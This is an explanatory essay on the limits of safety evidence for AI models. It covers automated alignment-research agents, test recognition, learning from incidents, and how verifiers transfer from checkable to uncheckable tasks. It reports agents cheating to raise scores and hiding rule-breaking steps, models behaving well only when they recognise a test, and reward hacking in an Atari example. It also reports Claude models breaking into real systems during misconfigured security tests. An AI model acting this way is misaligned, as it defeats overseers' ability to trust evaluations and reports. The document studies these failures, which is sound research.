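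*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's reconstruction of the August assessment, breaks it into claims and sub-claims. One claim is that the misbehaviour Anthropic has seen is concerning but not catastrophic, with no evidence that models are hiding anything worse. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The reconstruction lists two caveats to the claim about known misbehaviour. Deliberate underperformance on tests is hard to detect, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one of the incidents when it published the assessment.

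### Failures that a benchmark can measure

AI agents can do well at safety research when the target is a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, wrote the code and submitted the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours, trying 44 to 221 methods per fault.

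Chen and colleagues measured progress on each benchmark as

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined scores on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. An agent that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0%, instead of the 60% an ordinary average would give. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

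The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a goal). For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods Chen and colleagues selected worked on larger models too. The agents closed 82% of the gap on deception. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports 85%, compared with 20% for human researchers. The humans had up to eight hours each to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a score, so the comparison favours the agents.

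The experiment doesn't contradict Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues cite their paper to explain why they chose faults whose fixes can be tested with a benchmark instead of judged by a fallible person. When they applied their approach to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, its alignment scores came close to the released model's, but they caution that this result covers only the ten faults and doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. The remaining failures are also far too common to support a safety claim. If a model deceived people in half the test cases, closing 82% of the gap would still leave it deceiving them in 9%.

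Agents under pressure to raise a score may also cheat. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which a monitoring system flagged cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck, and others hid a step that broke the rules. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar trouble in three other projects, where agents often raised the chosen measure but missed the purpose of the task. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what the agents had done.

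### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did this, turning the pollution controls fully on only when it detected an official emissions test. Engineers designed that behaviour, but a language model might learn something similar in training without anyone intending it. It could detect a test from an artificial scenario, a suspiciously convenient password or a file name such as `scheming_test.py`.

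The rule of three is undermined when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model goes through three million trials without a failure, but it recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300,000 are evidence about real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognises every test, the trials set no bound on its failure rate in real use. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

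Researchers can make tests more realistic, check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, or study what happens inside the model. They still have to judge whether these methods are good enough. When Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", it did so partly because it believed the model wasn't deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence.

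### Learning from failures

A common reply to these worries is that engineering has always become safer through failure. No tester in 1930 could have shown that flying would become as safe as it is now. Investigators studied crashes, manufacturers changed their designs, and the accident rate fell. The same process could work for AI, and for many kinds of failure it already does. A model's users run far more trials in a week than its developer could, so if the model often gives bad medical advice, for example, the developer can find the fault and correct it in the next version.

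*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, because someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the cases in July and began a detailed analysis, and it could learn from them without anyone having died.

But people can learn only from failures they notice. Anthropic's first search of its records missed a fourth incident, which happened in January but was not discovered until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The models in these cases were not known to be hiding their actions, and a model that did hide them would be harder to catch.

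The lessons must also apply to the next system. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of small improvements can earn justified trust if each version stays in service long enough to build a track record and engineers understand how its parts interact. AI developers change their models quickly and understand much less well how those models work internally. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and had released Opus 5 by late July, with two versions in between.

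Even in aviation, a record of failures didn't always show engineers what to test for. In a comment on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, one reader recalls aircraft of the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while the autopilot worked as specified. Engineers had checked the automation against its specification, but pilots misunderstood what it was doing. Researchers from outside the field had to introduce the idea of such misunderstandings before anyone could test for them.

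Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues. He proposes using AI agents to do a large amount of experimental work on evaluation methods, including ways to detect scheming. For instance, researchers could plant known faults in models and count how many the agents find. This would let researchers learn from harmless failures, though planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Developers can also give models more freedom in stages, so that early mistakes stay small.

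The reply is weakest for a failure nobody could recover from, because the lesson would come too late. Years without such a failure are also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose an overseer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or to have a 10% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. After one year without a catastrophe, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 50% to 47%. After five years it is still 37%, assuming the developer has left the model unchanged.

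## Why transfer is harder than ordinary held-out generalization

A developer can't test a model's safety by waiting for a catastrophe, so they may want a verifier to judge the safety assessment. Suppose the verifier has scored 95% on held-out mathematics problems. To rely on it for safety assessments, the developer has to assume transfer, meaning that a verifier trained on one kind of task also judges another kind well. The test score becomes weaker evidence for that assumption as the new tasks differ more from those in the test.

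### From a held-out test to tasks without labels

An ordinary held-out test comes with a mathematical guarantee, provided the developer picks its n problems at random from a large collection. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, there is a chance of at least 1 − δ that the accuracy measured on the test is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the verifier's true accuracy on the whole collection. With 1,000 problems and a δ of 0.05, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points. A verifier that scores 95% on the test therefore has a true accuracy of at least 90.7%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many problems.

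The guarantee from a held-out test holds however the verifier works, even if it judges answers by their punctuation, but it covers only problems from the same collection as the training problems. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as a contract about average performance on future data from the training source.

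Sometimes only the mix of questions changes. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that moves to a new user. People generally agree on what spam is, but each receives a different mix of email. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The old test score no longer applies, but the developer can often correct it by reweighting the labelled emails to match the new user's mix, as long as they include every kind of email the new user gets.

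Reweighting doesn't help under concept shift, where the rule for a correct answer also changes. In mathematics, showing that a statement holds for the first million numbers doesn't prove that it holds for all of them. But if a million people have had a vaccine without a serious reaction, that is good evidence that such reactions are rare. A verifier that has learned to reject arguments that generalise from many examples will be wrong about the vaccine, and training it on more mathematics problems won't correct this. One verifier could apply both rules if it recognised which field a question came from, but mathematics problems alone provide no training signal for the medical rule.

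Even concept shift is manageable if the developer can get labels for the new tasks. A fresh test on 1,000 labelled medical arguments would have the same 4.3-point margin, and a test on 100 would have a 13.6-point margin. The developer could also train on those arguments. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training that gives a weight of α to errors on the new tasks and 1 − α to errors on the old ones. In an experiment on sentiment classification, some intermediate weights worked better than using only the old data, only the new data, or all examples weighted equally.

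With an uncheckable task, the developer has no labels to test on or add to the mix, so α has to be zero. If the new tasks have right answers, the verifier's error on them still exists, but the developer cannot measure it or train it away.

### What a bound on the error requires

Ben-David and colleagues also worked out how much a developer can conclude about new tasks without labels for them. Call the labelled tasks the source and the new tasks the target. With probability at least 1 − δ,

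ε<sub>T</sub> ≤ ε<sub>S</sub> + ½D + 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ

Here ε<sub>T</sub> is the verifier's error rate on the target, which the developer wants to know.

| Term | What it measures | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| ε<sub>S</sub> | The verifier's error rate on the source | Labelled source tasks |
| ½D | How much more or less often two verifiers can disagree on the target than on the source | Unlabelled tasks from both |
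| The square root | An allowance for estimating D from only m tasks of each kind | The number of tasks, and d, a measure of how complicated the verifiers' rules can be |
| λ | The error rates of the best single verifier on source and target, added together | Labels from both |

The second term, ½D, compares verifiers with each other instead of with an answer key. For any two verifiers of the same type, the developer can record how often they disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. ½D is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. If ½D is small, verifiers that usually agree on the source also usually agree on the target. The developer can estimate D by training a program to tell source tasks from target tasks. The more easily the program does this, the larger D is.

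Suppose a verifier makes errors on 5% of one school's algebra problems, and a second school's problems are so similar that ½D is 4%. If the allowance and λ are each 1%, the verifier's error rate at the second school is at most 11%.

The same calculation gives no useful limit for policy memos. A program can tell a mathematics problem from a policy memo every time, and a flexible type of verifier will include two verifiers that agree on every problem and disagree on every memo. ½D is then 100%, so the verifier could be wrong about every memo and still satisfy the bound. The allowance is also enormous for large models. If d is a billion, the developer needs about 900 billion tasks of each kind to bring it below 100%. The verifier's actual error may be far lower, but the developer would need some other reason to believe that.

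λ is the only term that needs labels from the target, and it can be large when everything else looks perfect. Suppose the source and the target contain exactly the same policy memos. The source's answer key follows the American government's 2003 guidance on discount rates, the target's key follows the 2023 revision, and the keys disagree about 30% of the memos. D is zero because the memos are identical, and the verifier may make no errors under the 2003 key. But on every memo where the keys disagree, a verifier that doesn't know which guidance applies must be wrong under one of them. λ is therefore at least 30%, and the developer can't discover this without the second key.

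A simpler version of Ben-David and colleagues' bound includes a term for the difference between the two rules for correctness, which they "expect to be small". That expectation is reasonable for spam, but less so for policy, where people often disagree about the rule itself.

### Two rules that pass the same test

Even if one verifier could do well on both kinds of task, training may not produce it. A verifier might learn to approve answers that are true, or answers that experts would find convincing. Suppose these two rules differ on only 1% of checkable tasks, because experts can usually spot a wrong answer to those, but on 30% of uncheckable tasks.

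| Rule | Accuracy on checkable tasks | Accuracy on uncheckable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Approve what is true | 100% | 100% |
| Approve what convinces experts | 99% | 70% |

If these were the only two rules a verifier could learn, ½D would be 29%, and λ would be zero because the truth rule makes no errors on either kind of task. Without the sampling allowance, the bound on the other rule's error rate on the uncheckable tasks is 1% + 29% + 0 = 30%, which equals its actual error rate there.

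In this idealized example, a single error on the held-out test would reveal that the verifier had learned the rule that tracks experts. Real verifiers also make ordinary mistakes, so the developer would see a score of perhaps 95% under one rule and 94% under the other. Hoeffding's inequality gives a test with 1,000 problems a margin of error of 4.3 points, and reducing that to half a point would take about 74,000 problems. Even if the developer knew that the verifier's exact accuracy was 94%, they couldn't tell which rule it had learned, because they don't know how many ordinary mistakes to expect.

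A developer who had both verifiers could look at the answers on which they disagree. For checkable tasks, the answer key would show which verifier was right. For uncheckable tasks, the developer could find without labels that the verifiers disagreed, say, 30% of the time. That would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show which verifier was wrong. Training also usually produces only one verifier.

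D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong rule. For example, a model for diagnosing skin lesions learned to rely on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The two-rule example would also become a structural failure if the answer key contained mistakes that experts had found convincing, because the rule that tracks experts would then score higher than the one that tracks the truth.

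Epidemic forecasts show how easily underspecification arises. In a standard model, each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days (a different D from the one in the bound). Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. If the observed rate is 0.2 a day, β could be 0.3 and D 10, or β could be 0.7 and D 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but with the first, 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, only about 4.5%. More case data from the same early weeks wouldn't show which pair is right, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

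D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in trained models. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary details such as a model's starting state. The classifiers' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary held-out pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The seed does not explain most of the drop, since the whole group did much worse. But the standard deviation was 24 times as large on the pixelated pictures, and accuracy on the ordinary ones did not reliably predict which classifiers would do best on them.

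The spread depended on the new test. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions, it was only about twice as large as on comparable ordinary pictures. In another experiment, 1,000 ways of predicting eye pressure from genes performed about equally well on a mostly British population, but their ranking there barely predicted their ranking in a second population (correlation 0.135).

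There is similar evidence for models that judge text. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models trained on human preferences. They were about equally accurate on held-out data but diverged on data from elsewhere. Two models from different pretraining runs (the first stage of training, on large amounts of general text) chose different answers from a set of 16 more than half the time. Some of those answers may have been equally good, so a different choice isn't always an error. Still, the preference labels evidently left a lot undetermined. Combining several reward models helps, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that it doesn't fully remove the blind spots a model can exploit.

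### Choosing the highest score

Overseers often use a verifier to choose the best of many answers, which can make a rare error common. If 1% of a model's answers are false but convincing, and the verifier gives these its highest scores, it will choose one of them from n independently sampled answers with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the verifier picks a false one |
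|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

The verifier misjudges only one answer in 100, but with 64 to choose from, it picks a false one almost half the time.

The problem is also worse on hard questions. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of incorrect ones. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it answers correctly only 1% of the time, about 83% of the accepted answers are wrong, because there are more wrong answers for the verifier to accept. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this effect and finds in practice that the more attempts a model needed before an answer passed, the more likely that answer was to be wrong.

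*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that with few candidates, selection works about as well as it would with a verifier that never accepted a wrong answer, but with many candidates, wrongly accepted answers limit how well it can do. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) recommends giving more weight to whether accepted answers are correct as the number of candidates grows. Missing a few correct answers matters less when there are plenty of others.

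*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the harm a bad verifier does on 512 school mathematics questions, with 32 answers to each. Without selection among the answers, the model was right about 21% of the time.

| Verifier | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 77% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 29% |
| Checks only the answer's format | 21% |

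A verifier whose accuracy fell from 100% to 70%, as in the example of the two rules, would thus add only about eight points, compared with 56 for a perfect verifier. These figures come from easy mathematics and flipped verdicts, so they don't predict the loss on policy memos. A verifier with one consistent weakness could do better or worse, depending on how often candidate answers triggered it.

Running more tests doesn't necessarily help. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied how a verifier chooses among 64 candidate programs when the task includes a false premise and the verifier writes its own tests. Raising the number of tests from five to 30 didn't change the rate of avoidable wrong choices on one benchmark and reduced it by only 2.6 points on another. The extra tests tended to leave out the cases that would have exposed the false premise.

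Training a model to get high scores from a verifier is a stronger form of selection. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an example from an Atari game. The researchers trained a reward model, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new player from scratch. The player's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game plummeted.

The researchers found this because the game had a real score. With mathematics problems, a developer can make the same comparison using an answer key, but a developer who trained a model to write policy memos would see only the verifier's score rise.

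### Checking is often easier than solving

These results show how transfer can fail, but not that it usually does. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which is one reason for optimism. Wei's example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. If judging a policy memo is also easier than writing one, a verifier might need only modest skill outside mathematics to be useful.

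Wei also gives examples of tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Even the website is only partly easy to check, because a layperson can see that photographs load but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The law applies to tasks that already have a good check, so it gives no reason to expect a verifier to work on tasks without such a check. Wei predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. If skills transferred easily from those tasks to others, the gap would be smaller.

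The case for optimism and the reply both use examples, because the essay doesn't measure how often checking is easier. Such a measurement wouldn't help with a contested premise such as the discount rate, because checking can't show which rate is right.

### Training on more kinds of task

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that broad enough training will generalize. In a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared today's reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks for rewards, with early language models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow set of literary texts and didn't generalize well to other kinds of writing, but GPT-2 did after training on a wide sample of the internet. Given a list of houses with sizes and prices, a model could continue the pattern without being taught to. Amodei sees reinforcement learning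 following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

He also said that labs "already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He still had some doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel, but he put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%.

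One experiment supports the general idea. D'Amour and colleagues also tested larger image classifiers that had first trained on about 300 million other pictures. These were right 86% of the time on the ordinary test, compared with 76% for the smaller ones, and 56% of the time on heavily pixelated pictures, compared with 20%. The improvement was much larger on the unfamiliar pictures, although the experiment can't separate the effect of more pictures from the effect of a larger model. The spread between seeds shrank for pixelated pictures but grew for pictures with altered contrast, so broad training can help a great deal and still leave important behaviour to chance.

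The comparison with GPT-2 is imperfect, because when a language model predicts the next word of a text, the text contains the answer. Researchers could therefore test GPT-2 on every kind of writing and see that it had generalized. Image researchers can do the same with pixelated pictures, because they know what each picture shows. On uncheckable tasks, researchers can't use this kind of test to tell whether broader training has worked.

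In reply to Amodei, Bowkis and colleagues accept that models do well at some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing. But people can recognise good writing, so developers can train models on human feedback or on the models' criticism of their own work. They think this explains the models' skill better than transfer from mathematics and code does. This explanation doesn't extend to tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because the feedback would be wrong.

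For tasks that are hard to check, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look similar, and a model that predicts the results well might have learned a lot about how models behave. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, it may have learned only how models behave in those tests. The developer also can't measure how well the skill transfers without a way to judge the experiments the model designs.

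Bowkis and colleagues worry more about the link between the proxy and the true task than about the ordinary change from training to deployment, because developers can handle that change by continuing to train on new data as it comes in. To validate the link, they suggest that researchers could either learn enough about generalization to predict when it will happen or get better at judging the true task. They also propose practising on tasks that an expert can judge but a novice can't, so that the novice works without an answer while the expert provides one for the researchers.

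Neither side offers decisive evidence. In the interview, Amodei reports what he has seen but gives no measurements of this kind of generalization. Bowkis and colleagues offer an alternative explanation for part of what he has seen, but no experiment that separates the two explanations. Both also mainly discuss models that perform tasks rather than check others' work, and a model could become good at writing policy memos without becoming good at finding flaws in other people's.

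Other commentators take positions in between. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* argues that Amodei is mostly right, since models often work well outside their training tasks, though not as well as on those tasks. It also says that many tasks have more checkable parts than they seem to. But as with conditional checking, the checkable parts may not include the premise that decides the question.

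In a forum comment, Pfau guesses that a model would need three to ten times as many training examples to improve at a hard-to-verify task by practising a nearby verifiable one. For example, the model might train on olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs. If this guess is right, the barrier is mostly the amount of training needed, at least for neighbouring tasks. But the developer would still need some way to judge clarity to know when the model had trained enough.

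### Using checkable research to automate the rest

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith is hopeful for a different reason. He proposes using the research that people can check to learn how to handle the research they can't, rather than relying on transfer to happen by itself.

He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, people check whether a measurement improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. They have a good record of answering these questions because they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker.

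Carlsmith calls research conceptual when the available methods can't check it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research, because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Forecasts about the distant future do count, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts need to be judged.

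Carlsmith thinks a good deal of alignment research is normal science. Researchers can experiment on AI models quickly and look inside them, which few biologists can do with a brain, so he wants AI agents to do a lot of experimental work on evaluation. They might train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1, test it at difficulty 2, and use the result to predict its performance at difficulty 3, where nobody can check the answers. They could also keep recent findings in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them.

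The physics experiment would be good evidence about harder physics problems but weaker evidence about the discount rate, because a dispute over what we owe to future generations isn't simply a harder physics problem. Carlsmith recognises that these experiments are harder to run in the fields closest to conceptual research, and suggests several substitutes. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. They could run backtests on events that happened after a model's training ended. They could also build a simulated society, ask for predictions about its future, and run it forward to check them.

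Each of these substitutes creates an answer key for a task that resembles an uncheckable one. This makes the labelled sample more varied and closer to the tasks that matter than mathematics alone would be. But the developer must still assume that real philosophical mistakes resemble planted ones, or that real societies resemble simulated ones.

Carlsmith also points out that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right. Researchers could use that agreement as labels, but a verifier trained on them would learn what convinces philosophers, which is the rule that did well on checkable tasks and badly on the others. That may be acceptable for Carlsmith's purpose, because he wants AI to match the best human researchers and then do far more research than they could, not to be right straight away. But an overseer who has to decide this month whether to deploy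 a model needs a verifier that identifies correct answers.

Historical evidence supports the first half of Carlsmith's case, because people have made steady progress in fields where they can run experiments. The second half, that automated experiments would make conceptual research much easier to evaluate, is a prediction. The objection that these experiments would still cover only tasks with known answers is also an argument, though results on image classifiers and reward models give some reason to take it seriously.

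Those results concern only what a developer can learn from a model's behaviour. Carlsmith also wants AI agents to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If developers could see whether a verifier was responding to the truth or to what experts find convincing, they wouldn't need labels to choose between the two rules. He isn't sure how much this research would achieve but thinks it could plausibly help quite a lot. Developers would first have to test the tools on verifiers whose rule they already knew.

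## What transfer experiments have measured

Several research teams have tested verifiers on kinds of task the verifiers were not trained on. To score a verifier, a team has to compare its judgements with a reference, such as an answer key, human ratings or a stronger model's verdicts. The choice of reference limits what the result can show about tasks with no accepted answer.

### A mathematics verifier in 14 subjects

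Zeng and colleagues tested whether PRMs trained on mathematics help with other subjects. They took up to 150 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro and had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, write many solutions to each question. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the multiple-choice key.

They took a vote among 16 solutions, weighting each by its PRM score. Suppose five solutions answer B and score 0.3 each, while three answer D and score 0.8 each. B would win a majority vote by five to three, but D wins the weighted vote by 2.4 to 1.5. If the PRM gave every solution the same score, the result would match the majority vote, so the gain over majority voting measures how much the PRM's scores help.

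The table gives the percentage of right answers under majority voting and the percentage-point gain from each of two PRMs. Math-Shepherd was trained on rollout labels, and Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM on human step labels.

| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | 1.73 | 4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | 3.34 | 2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 1.46 | 2.00 |
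| Psychology | 61.60 | −0.13 | 0.67 |
| Law | 35.93 | 1.31 | 0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | 0.34 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| History | 49.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| All except mathematics | 56.61 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

With 150 questions, a gain of 4.80 points is about seven questions. The Qwen PRM's gains in law, philosophy and history are less than one question each, so the order of those three subjects is meaningless. The small gain outside mathematics is better established because the last row covers about 1,900 questions.

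The mathematics PRMs probably failed in law because they didn't pick out the right answers, rather than because none of the 16 solutions was right. Zeng and colleagues trained a mathematics PRM further on solutions from all 14 subjects, and the resulting model, VersaPRM, beat the mathematics PRMs in every subject. Its lead in weighted voting was larger in subjects further from mathematics. In a separate comparison from the one in the table, VersaPRM improved on majority voting in law by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen PRM. A PRM can't produce a gain like this unless some of the solutions it chooses from are right.

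VersaPRM might have learned only what MMLU-Pro questions look like. To test this, the researchers trained one PRM on the mathematics part of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. Both training sets had the same format, but the PRM trained on the mixed sample did better, and was slightly better even in mathematics. This supports Amodei's view that broad training generalizes, at least among subjects that have answer keys.

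Some of the failure may also have come from a lack of knowledge. When the researchers started from a model specialised in mathematics, the multi-subject training helped less, which they attribute to the model's limited general knowledge. A verifier can't detect that a step misstates a legal rule if its training never covered the rule. A developer can fix that by using a model with broader knowledge.

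The experiment measures transfer from one checkable subject to others. Every question had one right option that somebody had already identified, even in law and philosophy, which seem full of contested questions. A multiple-choice test can cover what Kant thought about lying more easily than whether he was right.

### What the labeller needed to know

Zeng and colleagues used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to label the solution steps for VersaPRM. They gave Llama definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps, along with the correct answers. They then checked three solutions to each of 30 questions by hand, and agreed with its labels on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those in which it had flagged a mistake.

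Removing both the right answer and the definitions cut agreement on the first group from 83% to 7%, but on the second group only from 70% to 62%, so the labeller had apparently begun to find fault with almost everything. With the two groups weighted by their share of the full dataset, overall agreement would drop from about 76% to 38%.

The first group contained only 30 solutions, so the fall was from about 25 to two. That is too large to be chance, though a bigger sample could easily move the 7% by ten points. The researchers removed the definitions and the answer together, so the effect of each is unknown. A newer model would probably do better than this one did without them. But a developer working on an uncheckable task could supply only the definitions, because there would be no answer to give. VersaPRM's success outside mathematics depended on an answer key for both its training labels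 and its test.

### Different wording, same subject

Verifiers can also fail for reasons other than a change of subject. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A reasoning model answered them in responses averaging 4,553 tokens (words or parts of words). People labelled whether each response agreed with the reference answer, and these labels served as the ground truth. The verifiers also saw the reference answer, so their task was to check the response against it.

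The verifiers still made many mistakes, and mathematics was often the hardest subject. One specialised verifier, xVerify-8B-I, judged 96% of responses correctly in chemistry and 82% in mathematics. It recognised 96.5% of the correct answers in chemistry but only 56% in mathematics, perhaps because the same mathematical answer can be written in so many ways. Qwen2.5-14B, a general-purpose model, struggled with biology instead, scoring 55% there and 91% in physics when it had to give a verdict immediately.

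These differences come from errors in matching notation, units and names, and have little to do with how contested a subject is. Li and colleagues suggest training specialised verifiers on more varied forms of answer. Researchers who move a verifier from algebra to policy memos could mistake these errors for an effect of the more contested subject.

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, found that PRMs can fail to transfer even within mathematics. They tested PRMs on the work of seven language models. The PRMs improved the results of ordinary instruction-following models but not those of reasoning models, which they sometimes made worse. Ground truth was presumably an answer key, as is usual in mathematics. Reasoning models' output includes running comments on their own thinking, which standard written solutions lack.

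The researchers then examined one of the PRMs with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. Of the reasoning features they analysed, 80% responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, rather than mathematics. A held-out test wouldn't reveal this if right and wrong solutions were formatted as in training. The study is a small example of the interpretability work that Carlsmith hopes for. But a count of features doesn't show how strongly each one affects the score, so the PRM may rely on formatting for much more or much less than 80% of its judgement.

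### The same raters with different criteria

Most comparisons between checkable and uncheckable tasks change several things at once, including the topic, the difficulty and the people who supply the labels. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) held these fixed and changed only the rating criterion. The study used 1,182 answers, in eight Indian languages, to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people and five language models rated each answer, and the human ratings served as ground truth.

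One criterion, task quality, covered requirements that a rater could verify. The other two, which the paper counts as subjective, were whether the language was acceptable and whether the answer contained hallucinations (made-up claims). The table shows the average correlation between two raters.

| Criterion | Two people | A model and a person | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 |
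| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 |

On task quality, the models agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other. On the subjective criteria, the figures were 58% and 66%.

People also agreed less with each other on the subjective criteria, and no judge can match raters whose scores are partly noise. A standard correction allows for this. Suppose each person's rating is a shared opinion plus an independent error. If two people's ratings have a correlation of r<sub>HH</sub>, and a model's and a person's have a correlation of r<sub>LH</sub>, the model's correlation with the shared opinion is

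r<sub>LH</sub> / √r<sub>HH</sub>

The resulting values are 0.61 for task quality, 0.35 for acceptable language and 0.40 for hallucinations. The models matched people's shared opinion much less closely on the subjective criteria, and noise in the human judgments doesn't explain the difference.

The models' ratings on those criteria agreed with each other about as well as people's did. An overseer who saw only the models' ratings might take this agreement as a sign of accuracy, as with the ten rat studies. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that combining more models brought the result closer to the models' consensus but no closer to the human one. They warn against the common practice of scoring a model against people's average rating. Using the average of three people raises the model's correlation on task quality from 0.418 to 0.519, because an average contains less noise. The model then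 seems to beat the 0.474 correlation between two people, which was measured without averaging.

The study has only one verifiable criterion and two subjective ones, so something else about task quality could account for the gap. The raters could also be wrong. Many made-up claims can be looked up, and a model with more knowledge than the three raters might correctly identify a hallucination they all missed, which the study would count as a failure to agree.

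*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether models that choose the better of two responses also explain the choice soundly. Preference labels from an existing dataset determined which choice was right. A right choice came with a flawed explanation 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised judge. On mathematics problems, a right answer seldom came with invalid reasoning, as Uesato and colleagues had expected.

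Luck may explain part of that difference, though. A guess between two responses is right half the time, whereas a guess at a mathematical answer is almost always wrong. If mathematics problems offered two options, they might produce many more right answers for bad reasons. Either way, a verifier trained only on whether choices were right or wrong would learn from a lot of bad explanations.

### Agreement about the parts

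A newer study found more encouraging results for judgements of taste. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two models preferred different responses, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which response had more of an attribute. In one case, 19 models split eight to 11 over which of two home workout plans they preferred. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight rated the first more insightful.

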